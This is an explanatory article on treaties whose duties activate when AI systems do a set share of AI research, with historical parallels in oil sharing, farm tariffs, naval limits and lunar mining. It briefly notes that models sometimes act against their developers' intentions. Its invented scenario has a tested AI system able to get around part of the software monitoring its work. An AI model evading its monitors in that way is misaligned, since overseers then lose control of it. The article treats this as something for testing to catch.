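# International agreements that activate when AI research automation milestones are reached

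## What is a conditional agreement on AI research automation?

A conditional agreement on AI research automation is a treaty or similar pact between states whose main duties take effect only when AI systems do an agreed share of the work of developing AI. Until then, the parties do little more than report to one another. Afterward, they might have to disclose what their developers are building, test systems jointly, or slow development together. No states have concluded such an agreement as of December 2026. The idea draws on older treaties, and it has become a practical question because AI companies now use the systems they sell to do much of their own engineering.

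### How much of AI research do AI systems do?

AI research automation means AI systems doing work that human researchers and engineers used to do in developing AI. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, divides this work into engineering and research. Engineering includes writing code, setting up computing infrastructure and overseeing model training. Research includes choosing experiments, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. Automation has gone much further in engineering than in research.

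In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits until early 2025. In September 2026 Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions, according to the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show a ten-point rise in four months. The May figure covers lines merged into production software. The prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a bundle of edits, as Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*. By June Anthropic's leaders already estimated that Claude's share was 90 percent or more if scripts and experimental code were included. The volume of code is an even less reliable measure. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per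 day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic thought that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The prospectus gives a multiple of more than 45 for the following quarter.

AI can automate research work without choosing the research problem. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents built on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules.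 The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

Anthropic also tested its models' judgement more directly, asking them for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic later estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), so people still lead most of it.

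Recursive self-improvement lies at the far end of this line, where AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human direction. The idea is usually traced to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence (*RSI Is the New AGI*). People use the term loosely. Anthropic's June essay describes recursive self-improvement as a possible future development. Three months later, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it was starting to happen across the industry, apparently meaning the acceleration that partial automation already brings. If a treaty simply named "recursive self-improvement" as its condition, the parties could disagree about whether they had already met it or were still years away.

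### Why governments might care

Amodei argues that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and that this could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control the results. Anthropic admits in its amended prospectus that its data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it may not recognise a significant acceleration until after it has happened (Europa Press, *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*, 2026). Governments see less than the company does, so they would presumably find out even later. Today's models also occasionally act against their developers' intentions, and Anthropic's June essay raises the possibility that such faults could compound as models build further models.

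Automating AI research could also shift the balance of power between states. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published in September 2026, puts US developers six months to a year ahead of Chinese ones. If US developers began to advance twice as fast and Chinese developers did not, a six-month lead would contain a year's worth of progress at the old pace, and the lead would keep growing. The follower (the state whose developers are behind) therefore has reason to fear such a speedup, while the leader has reason to want it.

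The best outside evidence on the acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, studied the company for 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80 percent of the acceleration. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the multiple ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. This range matters because a government could wait if it believed the lowest figure, but probably not if it believed the highest.

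Bottlenecks may also slow automation. Anthropic found that once Claude produced more code, human review became the constraint, and shortages of chips or electricity could be constraints on a larger scale. Some observers also suspect a marketing motive. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) points out that the June essay appeared about a week after the company filed confidential papers for its listing. METR's findings make it hard to dismiss the essay's warning as nothing but marketing. They do not settle how far automation will go, but states that disagree about this can still agree on what they would do if it went far.

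### The five parts

In its essay favouring a verified pause, Anthropic writes that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A full agreement also needs to set duties for before and after the trigger, which makes five parts.

Standing duties, such as reporting, apply from the day the agreement enters into force. Without reporting, nobody would have the figures to tell how far automation had gone, and inspectors would meet for the first time during a crisis.

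The trigger is the condition in the agreement's text that brings its dormant duties into force. A milestone is any stated level of AI research automation, and companies and researchers often name them. A milestone becomes a trigger only when the parties to an agreement attach duties to it.

Determination is the formal finding that the parties have reached the trigger. A recent case suggests that this finding can be hard to make. Anthropic has its own early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR had extensive non-public data and the company's cooperation. If a reviewer with those advantages could conclude only that a crossing was "plausible",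 two rival states are unlikely to reach a definite answer unless they have settled beforehand who decides, on what evidence and by what majority.

Once the determination takes effect, the dormant duties become activated duties. These can be mild, such as notifying the other side or admitting its experts to a joint evaluation. They can also include pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI systems become more capable. The strictest form of pacing is a complete pause.

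The ending rule determines whether the activated duties stop on a set date, after a vote, or when tests give a specified result. A party that leads in AI will be reluctant to accept limits that only its rival can lift, but limits that either party can drop after two weeks are of little use.

### An invented example

Suppose two invented states, Norland and Sarda, sign an agreement in March 2027, and it enters into force in September after both legislatures approve it. Norland leads Sarda in AI by about nine months.

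Starting in September, each government collects a quarterly figure from every large AI developer in its territory: the share of research projects that AI systems carried from question to written result without a person directing the steps. Both governments use the same counting manual. Four inspectors from each state work in the other's capital to verify what the other party is doing, and they may ask for project logs. For more than a year, these standing duties are the only activity under the agreement.

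The trigger is a share of at least 50 percent at any one developer in either state for two consecutive quarters. Norland's largest developer reports 44 percent in the first quarter of 2029, 52 percent in the second, and 55 percent in the third. Sarda then invokes the agreement. The developer objects that the manual inflates its numbers by counting routine tuning runs as research.

The dispute goes to a seven-member panel, with three members from each state and a chair whom both accepted in 2027. The panel has 30 days and needs five votes, so Sarda cannot win without at least one member from Norland. The panel's staff review the logs, exclude the tuning runs and arrive at 51 and 53 percent. The panel then makes the determination, with five members voting yes.

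The activated duties begin the next day in both states. Norland has a week to tell Sarda what the developer's newest system can do, and a joint team has 90 days to test it. Meanwhile, no developer in either country may start a training run larger than its own largest so far. Sarda's developers have reached only 30 percent, but the limit covers them too, because they could otherwise use the time to catch up.

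Under the rule for ending, the limits expire after 180 days unless five panel members vote to extend them. Five members can also vote to lift them early. The joint team finds that the system can get around part of the software that monitors its work. The developer repairs the monitoring, a second round of tests reveals no way around it, and the panel lifts the limits on day 130. The quarterly reports continue, and the two governments start to negotiate a higher trigger.

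The example optimistically assumes that the parties keep to the agreement. By 2029, a new government in Norland might not want to give up 130 days of a nine-month lead to keep its predecessor's promise, and Sarda would have known this in 2027. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise to do something later because it will then have reason not to do it.

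### Bans, company promises and unratified treaties

An immediate ban imposes its main duty as soon as it enters into force. For example, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. They eliminated 2,692 in total, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A conditional agreement, by contrast, leaves AI research automation lawful until the trigger occurs, and possibly afterward if the activated duties are only notification and testing.

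A company's promise to act at a risk threshold looks more like a conditional agreement, because it also has a condition and a consequence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, sets a threshold for automated research. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate and automation is plausibly a major reason. Meeting the threshold triggers internal measures, including stronger security, comprehensive logging of AI development, and risk reports with outside review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, covers the February 2026 version and describes the unconditional part as a commitment to pursue goals in the company's safety roadmap. The policy itself says that those goals are "not hard commitments".

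The larger difference is that Anthropic judges its own models, and its board can approve changes to its policy. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. The February overhaul, Nolan recounts, dropped a central pledge never to train a system without an advance guarantee that the safety measures were adequate. The company reasoned that stopping alone while competitors continued would help nobody. That argument is reasonable, and it also supports agreements that bind the competitors. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatic acceleration, based on expected rather than current models. According to Europa Press, it also told them it was considering an update to the policy to keep humans in charge of development.

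A conditional agreement is dormant for a different reason than a treaty that states have signed but not brought into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and was still not in force a quarter of a century later, because some of the states whose ratification it required had not consented to be bound. The parties to a conditional agreement have already consented, and its standing duties already bind them. Its other duties take effect when a laboratory reaches the specified AI research automation milestone. The parties must then carry out those duties, withdraw or break the agreement, whereas a state that has only signed a treaty can still decline to ratify it.

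The two leading AI powers have so far agreed on much less. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The September wording, quoted from both governments in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), does not mention any level of AI research automation or any duty that reaching one would trigger. Chris McGuire, a former US arms control official who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, considered any US-China agreement governing AI development "exceedingly unlikely under current strategic conditions", though he thought Washington could take steps to improve the odds.

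## How have treaties with a measured trigger worked?

States have tied duties to a number in oil supply, farm trade, nuclear testing and asteroid impacts. The results are mixed. Governments have disputed figures that look simple, declined to act after a country passed the agreed level, and waited three decades for a few ratifications. The oil treaty comes closest to a conditional agreement on AI, because it combines standing duties, a measured trigger, a finding by officials and heavy duties that take effect only when activated.

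### Oil sharing after a 7 percent loss

When Arab producers cut their oil exports in 1973, the industrial countries could not agree on a joint response. Their common forum, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, could act only if every member agreed. In 1974 sixteen governments signed a treaty that created the International Energy Agency (IEA) and an oil-sharing system for it to run.

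The *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), the treaty's current text, gives members duties even when there is no emergency. They must hold emergency oil reserves, now set at 90 days of net imports, keep a plan ready for cutting consumption, and pass their oil companies' data to the agency's Secretariat.

The dormant duties come into force when the members' combined daily oil supply falls, or can reasonably be expected to fall, by at least 7 percent of their average daily consumption over four recent quarters. Each member must then cut its consumption by 7 percent, or by 10 percent if the loss reaches 12 percent. Members with more than their share of the available oil must supply those with less. A single member can also claim oil when a loss of supply lowers its consumption by more than 7 percent. It absorbs the first 7 percent itself, and the other members make up the rest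 in proportion to their consumption.

Activation follows a fixed timetable:

1. The Secretariat consults oil companies and makes a finding that supplies have fallen, or will probably fall, by the stated amount. It reports the finding at once to the Management Committee.
2. The committee meets within 48 hours to check the data. It has another 48 hours to report to the Governing Board, the members' main decision-making body.
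3. The Board meets within 48 hours of receiving the report.
4. The Board then has 48 hours to vote against activation, to activate only some of the measures or to change the deadline. Without such a vote, the activation stands.
5. Members carry out the measures within 15 days.

*The History of the International Energy Agency* (1994), the agency's own account of its first twenty years, puts the longest possible wait at 24 days. Stopping activation takes about three quarters of the member countries, together holding at least 60 percent of the voting power. A simple majority can later reverse that decision. The measures lapse once the Secretariat finds that the loss has dropped below the threshold, unless a special majority keeps them going.

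This default would have helped Sarda in the invented example of Norland and Sarda, where it needed five of the panel's seven votes to bring the limits into force. Under the oil rule, the staff's figures of 51 and 53 percent would have brought them into force unless five members had voted against them. Norland's three members could not have stopped the limits even with the chair on their side. The Iran sanctions snapback used a similar default, but a state's declaration triggered it rather than a measurement.

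The calculation is less automatic than the voting. The Secretariat can calculate normal supplies from past statistics, but for disrupted supplies it may need a forecast of what companies would otherwise have delivered and an estimate of the net worldwide loss, based on information from governments, diplomats and the industry. In 1981 the US Congress's audit office, GAO, doubted that the system would work, citing errors in the data, misleading figures for emergency stocks and the lack of a comprehensive way to settle price disputes.

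The treaty has no formal penalties, but its formula discourages free riding. It calculates each member's share of the oil as if that member had cut its consumption and kept up its reserves. A member that has done neither gets no extra oil to cover the resulting shortfall.

### Sweden's request in 1979

The revolution in Iran nearly stopped the country's oil exports in December 1978. By March 1979 the IEA expected a shortage of about 2 million barrels a day, roughly 5 percent of its members' consumption and less than the 2.8 million or so needed to activate the group trigger. The Governing Board instead asked members to cut their combined demand by 5 percent, and stated that this was a political commitment with no legal force. The IEA's history criticizes the decision because a target for the whole group left no individual country accountable for missing it.

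Some individual members had meanwhile lost more than 7 percent. In May, Sweden asked the Board to activate the single-country trigger, the only formal request for activation in the agency's first twenty years. The treaty makes no exception for the cause of a shortfall, but the Board found too little support for activation and sent the case to the Secretariat for further study. The Secretariat attributed the shortage to a severe winter, reduced Soviet deliveries, price controls and technical problems. Several large oil companies said they were willing to consider helping, the causes eased, and the Board never activated the system. A British minister later told Parliament that two members had temporary shortfalls above 7 percent between 1978 and 1980, and that both had managed without the sharing scheme (Hansard, 1982).

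This could be seen as a success, since Sweden got through the shortage without forcing twenty or so governments to redirect oil. It also exposed a gap in the default rule. Activation proceeds unless members vote to stop it, but only once the Secretariat has made a finding. If a country requests a finding and gets none within 72 hours, it can take its case to the Board, where it needs a majority in favour of activation. Sweden was apparently in that position and did not have the votes.

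In June 1980 Ulf Lantzke, the agency's executive director, wrote to the members at the Board's request to explain which cases the system was for. He listed export cuts with economic or political motives, and interruptions caused by war or major natural disasters. He excluded normal market fluctuations, ordinary operating difficulties, strikes, and shortages likely to end soon. The Board then added the letter to its emergency manual. From then on, a country that had lost 8 percent of its oil also had to show that the loss had a cause the letter accepted.

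### Why members prefer to release stocks

The 1979 crisis also showed that a 7 percent trigger was too high to prevent serious economic damage. The group's supply loss never came close to that level, yet oil prices doubled during 1979 and reached about $40 a barrel in late 1980, after war broke out between Iraq and Iran. In 1981 and 1984 the members therefore agreed on procedures for smaller disruptions that emphasized releasing emergency stocks together. The Secretariat argued that this would add oil to the market immediately and reassure buyers who might otherwise panic. It would also spare governments from having to tell companies where to send their cargoes.

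These procedures have no numerical threshold. Under the 1984 decision, the Board meets when its chairman determines there is a "significant net loss" of world oil supplies, and members that want to release stocks work out their contributions with one another. According to the IEA's history, the drawback of this flexibility is that nothing happens without a political decision. The sharing system remains available for the worst cases.

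The measured trigger in the International Energy Agency (IEA) treaty has never been used. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six collective actions since 1974, all taken without it. Members released stocks in 1991 during the Gulf crisis, in 2005 after hurricanes in the Gulf of Mexico, in 2011 during the Libyan civil war, twice in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, and in 2026.

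The latest case severely tested whether members would return to the 7 percent rule. War broke out in the Middle East on February 28, 2026, and traffic through the Strait of Hormuz collapsed. *Oil & Gas Journal* (2026) reported that Gulf producers had to cut their output by at least 10 million barrels a day, close to a tenth of world consumption. The war was also plainly the kind of cause Lantzke had in mind. These cuts do not prove that the members had reached 7 percent, because the calculation uses the net loss. An IEA commentary (2026) describes large offsets: a surplus of oil before the war, alternative export routes, and a surge in exports from other suppliers, above all the United States.

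The members acted before settling the figure. On March 11 the IEA (2026) announced that all 32 had agreed to release 400 million barrels, the largest release in its history. The IEA did not mention the 7 percent trigger in the announcement. It later put the confirmed contributions at 426 million barrels, of which the United States promised 172 million.

The decision came 11 days after the war began, less than half the 24 days that the treaty's automatic route can take. Delivery was slower, and in October, with diesel prices at record highs in many markets, the members agreed to speed up the release and put diesel first (Abnett and Hansen, 2026, *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*). By the middle of that month they had released about 330 million barrels and had about 100 million left to release (Xinhua, 2026, *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels*).

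IEA members reached unanimity easily in 2026 because they are mostly allies and most of them want cheaper oil at the same time. Two rivals in AI would find unanimity much harder, so they would need a default that takes effect without a new agreement. The IEA's experience therefore doesn't show that discretion works better than a trigger.

### Extra tariffs on farm imports

The Agreement on Agriculture of the World Trade Organization (WTO), in force since 1995, made countries replace import quotas and similar barriers with tariffs. Many feared that cheap food imports would then rise sharply. Article 5, the special safeguard, allows an importing country to add a temporary duty if imports of a product surge or their price collapses. It covers only products for which the country replaced its old barriers with tariffs and reserved the right to use the safeguard in its list of commitments. Nearly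 forty members reserved that right.

The volume trigger depends on imports' share of domestic consumption. It starts at 125 percent of average imports over the previous three years if that share is no more than 10 percent, at 110 percent if it is between 10 and 30 percent, and at 105 percent if it is higher. The importer then adds the latest annual change in consumption, but the trigger cannot fall below 105 percent of average imports. Suppose a country has imported an average of 1,000 tonnes of butter a year, or 8 percent of its consumption, and consumption rose by 50 tonnes last year. It may charge an extra duty once imports pass 1,300 tonnes. The extra duty can be up to a third of the ordinary tariff and expires at the end of the year.

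The price trigger applies to each shipment. The benchmark is the product's average reference price from 1986 to 1988, and the permitted extra duty rises as the import price falls further below it. With a benchmark of $100, a shipment at $90 faces no extra duty. At $70 the importing country may add $6, which is 30 percent of the gap beyond the first $10, and at $50 it may add $14. A country cannot use the price and volume triggers on the same product at once.

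The importing country calculates for itself whether the trigger has been met, and nobody else has to approve the finding. The country must notify the WTO's agriculture committee within ten days of acting and offer to consult its trading partners. Meeting the trigger permits the country to depart from its usual obligations but does not require it to act. The United States, the European Union and Japan have all used the safeguard, while many other countries with the same right have rarely used it.

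Even a price trigger needed interpretation. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled on Brazil's challenge to the extra duties that the European Communities were charging on its poultry. It decided that the import price did not include the ordinary customs duty. Including the duty would have made the price less likely to fall below the trigger. The Appellate Body also found that the Europeans should have compared the trigger with the price of the actual shipment, but they had used a representative price for the product. Inflation has also made the trigger harder to reach. A price from the late 1980s is now low for most foods, so a product can become much cheaper in real terms without falling to that level. A fixed level for AI might go out of date in months.

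### The 44 ratifications of the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Article XIV brings it into force 180 days after all 44 named states have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Checking whether this condition has been met requires no judgement, since the UN Secretary-General receives the ratifications and anyone can count them.

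The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it, so each of them has a veto. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed without ratifying, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. During the negotiations, India had objected to making its own ratification a condition. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, which brought the number of missing ratifications to nine. The states that have ratified can meet to discuss how to speed up entry into force, but they cannot waive the condition.

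The test ban had a strict rule because a ban that left out states able to build nuclear weapons would have been worth much less to the others. An AI agreement without the United States or China would have the same weakness, but that does not mean every state with a data centre should have to ratify before the agreement can start.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring system is already operating. A preparatory commission has built a worldwide network of stations that monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles, and the network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

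### Warning thresholds for asteroids

The asteroid thresholds are not legally binding. Two groups formed with United Nations endorsement in 2013 use them. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which links observatories and space agencies, issues a warning when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which space agencies consider how to deflect asteroids, should start planning when an object larger than about 50 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. The recommended threshold for preparations on the ground is a 10 percent chance of impact within 20 years for objects larger than about 20 metres.

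A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. By late January 2025, its estimated chance of hitting Earth on December 22, 2032 had passed 1 percent, and astronomers thought it was 40 to 90 metres across. The International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first impact warning on January 29. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group met soon afterward and decided to wait for more observations before recommending anything. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 percent on February 18, then fell well below 1 percent within days as astronomers calculated the orbit more precisely.

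The system worked, but the alarm was false. Such false alarms are expected because an early estimate of an orbit covers a wide range of paths. As that range narrows, the calculated risk often rises until the range no longer includes Earth. Governments could tolerate this false alarm because the response was a notice and some meetings. If a risk above 1 percent had obliged them to build a spacecraft, they would probably have wanted a higher threshold or a longer wait. Similarly, parties to an AI agreement should find it much easier to accept an early, unreliable trigger for notification than for a pause.

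### What a number settles

A numerical trigger is useful because parties can settle the required size of a change before anyone knows who will gain or lose. In Sweden's case, the dispute was about whether its shortage was the kind that counted. Brazil and the Europeans accepted the trigger price but disagreed about what to compare with it. Treaties can define such terms in advance, but in both cases the parties discovered the problem only when money or oil was at stake.

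A numeric trigger is less effective at getting anyone to act. The oil treaty has the best rule for this, and I expect its default to be worth copying in an AI agreement, but it depends on officials being willing to make the first finding.

 It also matters how openly they can see the quantity they are measuring.

Ratifications are the easiest to observe because they are public documents. Asteroids come next, since observatories in many countries can track the same object and check one another's calculations. No government can hide an asteroid or change its orbit. The importer's own customs offices record farm imports, but the exporting country has records of the same shipments. Oil is harder because the net loss is partly an estimate, though producers, shippers and refiners all count the barrels.

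AI research automation is harder to observe than any of these treaty triggers. It has no agreed unit, and choosing among the candidate measures is a separate problem. A few companies hold the evidence, and nobody outside them has matching records. Even with access to Anthropic, METR got widely different estimates of the acceleration in research from different methods.

Sweden wanted to show that it had passed the 7 percent trigger because it would have received oil, whereas a leading AI developer that passed a trigger would face testing or a slowdown, and its government might lose part of its lead. The officials making the finding would therefore need their own access to the developer's records, because the developer would have the best evidence and little reason to share it.

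## How have treaties triggered by a declaration worked?

A treaty can avoid measurement problems by letting one party's claim start the process. Sweden would not have needed the Secretariat's figures in 1979 if its own declaration had been enough. The drawback is that the other parties must accept a judgement they may consider wrong or dishonest.

Naval treaties of the 1930s let a government declare that its security required more or bigger ships. In a 1979 agreement, states promised to set rules for mining the Moon once mining was about to become feasible. A 1994 agreement lets a state trigger a two-year deadline for rules on seabed mining, and a 2015 Security Council resolution let a single state start the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran.

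### The escalator clause of 1930

In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan capped their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not accept those limits. According to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), the three governments added an escape clause as an afterthought, mainly because the rivalry between France and Italy in the Mediterranean could threaten Britain.

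Article 21 of the 1930 London Naval Treaty, reproduced by the National Library of New Zealand, let Britain, the United States or Japan exceed its limits if its security needs were "in the opinion of that Party materially affected" by new construction in a country outside the limits. The country invoking the clause had to notify the other two of the increase it wanted and give reasons, but nobody reviewed those reasons before it could go ahead. The other two could then make a proportionate increase in the same category of ship.

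Britain used the clause in July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap at the end of the year. It had a good case, because European states outside the limits had started or planned more than 70 submarines, and Britain had only 27 new destroyers coming to replace 117 that were wearing out. By early September the United States had announced, "very reluctantly", that it would keep the same tonnage, and Japan had announced that it would keep surplus destroyers and submarines to match. The New Zealand Herald complained that a problem centred on the Mediterranean had spread to the Pacific.

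Britain had named destroyers, so the right to match covered only destroyers, and Japan apparently needed a declaration of its own to keep its extra submarines. US officials urged it to make one. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* (December 1936) records that Washington accepted Japan as the "sole judge" of its security needs, on condition that it used Article 21. Japan cited the requirements of national defense "in the present international situation". It did not mention new construction by an outside power, which the article required, but the US officials did not object. On December 28 Japan gave formal notice that it would keep 15,598 extra tons of submarines, and Britain gave notice that it would keep five light cruisers (Press, *British and Japanese Naval Policy*, 1936).

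### Japan's silence and the battleship limit

The next naval treaty, which Britain, the United States and France signed in March 1936, limited the size of individual ships instead of total tonnage. The full text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limited battleships to 35,000 tons. It limited guns to 14 inches if all the powers that had signed the Washington naval treaty of 1922 agreed to this by April 1, 1937, and to 16 inches otherwise. They did not all agree, so the 14-inch limit never took effect. The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)* shows that the U.S. government was still asking the British, French, Italian and Japanese governments afterward whether they would keep to 14 inches.

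Japan had refused to join the 1936 treaty, and Article 25 protected the parties against countries outside it. This escalator clause was stricter than the one in the 1930 treaty. A party could invoke it only if an outside power had "authorised, constructed or acquired" a ship over the limits, which is a question of fact. The party then judged for itself how far it needed to depart from the limits. It had to notify the others of the precise departure and the reasons, and all of them had to consult on keeping the departures small. Three months after the first notice, every party was free of the limits unless they had agreed otherwise.

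By early 1938, Japan was persistently reported to be building oversized battleships, and a question in the British Parliament put them at 43,000 tons. On February 5, the three governments told Japan that they would resume their liberty of action unless it gave explicit assurances that the reports were unfounded, as Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden explained (Hansard, 1938). Without such assurances, according to the note quoted in ibiblio's *Events Leading Up to World War II*, the reports "must be deemed to be authentic".

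Japan declined a week later and also turned down talks on future limits for tonnage and guns, Eden told Parliament (Hansard). It argued that exchanging information would achieve nothing fair while no treaty limited the total size of navies. It also saw "no logical reasoning" in assuming that a country withholding information must be building illegal ships, according to *Details Refused* in Papers Past. This objection was reasonable, since Japan was not a party to the treaty and owed nobody a report, and a weaker navy has an ordinary motive for secrecy.

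In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, sent on March 8, US Secretary of State Hull (1938) told the embassy in London that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship, so using Article 25 was open to serious objection. He relied on Japan's refusal to provide information, which he thought definitely affected American security. Article 26 covered changes of circumstance that affected a party's security and required no proof of a foreign ship. However, it released a party only from its announced building program for the year and left the limits on size in place, so a government that wanted bigger battleships had to use Article 25.

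Britain and the United States both invoked the clause at the end of March. In its note, summarized in Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, Britain said it had to treat the reports as substantially correct because Japan would not deny them. France said it would invoke the clause only if another European power exceeded 35,000 tons.

The inference was right. Japan had laid down the battleship Yamato in November 1937, three months before the notes. The finished ship displaced about 64,000 tons at normal load and carried 18.1-inch guns. The treaty measured ships without fuel, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but Yamato was well over both the limit and the rumored 43,000 tons.

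The three months of consultation preserved some limits on battleships. In March Hull had not wanted any upper limit on their size, but on June 30 the United States signed a protocol with Britain and France that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left the limit on guns at 16 inches. Britain had wanted a lower tonnage limit, and the First Lord of the Admiralty, Duff Cooper, called 45,000 tons the lowest figure they could agree on, according to Hansard. Britain said it would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped the other European powers would do the same. Germany signed a similar protocol the same day, and Italy joined the three-power protocol in December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

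Drawing on the 1938 case, an AI agreement could give each party a standing duty to report and treat a refusal to report as reaching the trigger. This would be fairer than the inference drawn in 1938, because a state that refused to report would have agreed to the rule beforehand. The rule would still not apply to states outside the agreement.

### Rules for the Moon when the time comes

The UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), usually known as the Moon Agreement, contains a promise that resembles a conditional agreement on AI more closely than the naval clauses do, because it concerns a technology that the parties expected but that did not yet exist. In Article 11(5), they undertake to set up an international regime to govern the exploitation of the Moon's natural resources when it "is about to become feasible".

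The agreement does not name anyone to decide when mining is imminent. It requires the parties to report resources they discover, as far as practicable, and Article 18 provides for a review conference. A third of the parties (currently six) can request the conference, and a majority (currently nine) must agree. The conference would have to consider the promised regime in light of technological developments, but it would not have to do more than that. A single party that believes mining is imminent can call for consultations, but it cannot start negotiations on the regime by saying so.

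The drafters' wording "purposely was vague" so that everyone would accept it, according to Sterns and Tennen's *Utilization of Extraterrestrial Resources* (1992). The UN committee that wrote the text worked by consensus, so any one of its 47 members could block it. The committee spent most of the 1970s on the dispute over resources. Western states wanted a right to commercial use, the Soviet bloc opposed private profit in space, and developing countries wanted international control and a share of the benefits.

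As a result, lawyers disagreed about what the parties could do in the meantime. On a strict reading, nobody may use lunar resources commercially until the regime exists. On a looser one, the parties have promised only to try to create a regime, and companies may start without it. In *Free Enterprise and the Proposed Moon Treaty*, Dula, who opposed the treaty, attributed part of the disagreement to the verb "undertake", which can mean either promise or attempt. He concluded that the text as a whole blocked commercial use until a regime was in place. The chief US delegate, Neil Hosenball, had declared that the treaty imposed no moratorium. If the strict reading is right, a state that wants to delay mining has a reason to delay the regime.

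Few states have accepted the Moon Agreement. The United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* lists 17 parties, after Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024. The United States, Russia and China are not parties, and France and India signed the agreement in the early 1980s but never ratified it.

Forty-seven years after the promise, a UN working group is drafting principles for space resources. Its chair, Steven Freeland, told the UN's space law subcommittee in April 2026 that the group hoped for consensus by 2027 (United Nations, *Outer Space*). These principles would not be the regime that Article 11(5) promises. Freeland and Ahmed's July 2025 *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* includes a proposed sentence stating that the principles create no legally binding rights or obligations. It also notes, in text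 that is likewise not yet agreed, that "space resources" has no internationally agreed definition. One delegation that described plans for a lasting presence on the Moon told the 2026 session that states "do not need further legally binding agreements" (United Nations).

The phrase "about to become feasible" is as open to dispute as "recursive self-improvement" would be in an AI treaty. States that expect to benefit from mining can say that it is not yet about to become feasible, and nobody has the authority to overrule them.

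### Nauru starts a two-year clock

The rules for mining the deep seabed corrected this defect by letting one state call for the missing rules and setting a deadline. The International Seabed Authority, created under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, controls mining beyond national waters. It has issued rules for exploration but not the rules companies need for commercial extraction, known as the mining code.

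Under a 1994 agreement that modified the convention, a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the Authority's Council to finish the rules. The Council then has two years to do so. If it misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "none the less consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's plan, based on the convention and any provisional rules.

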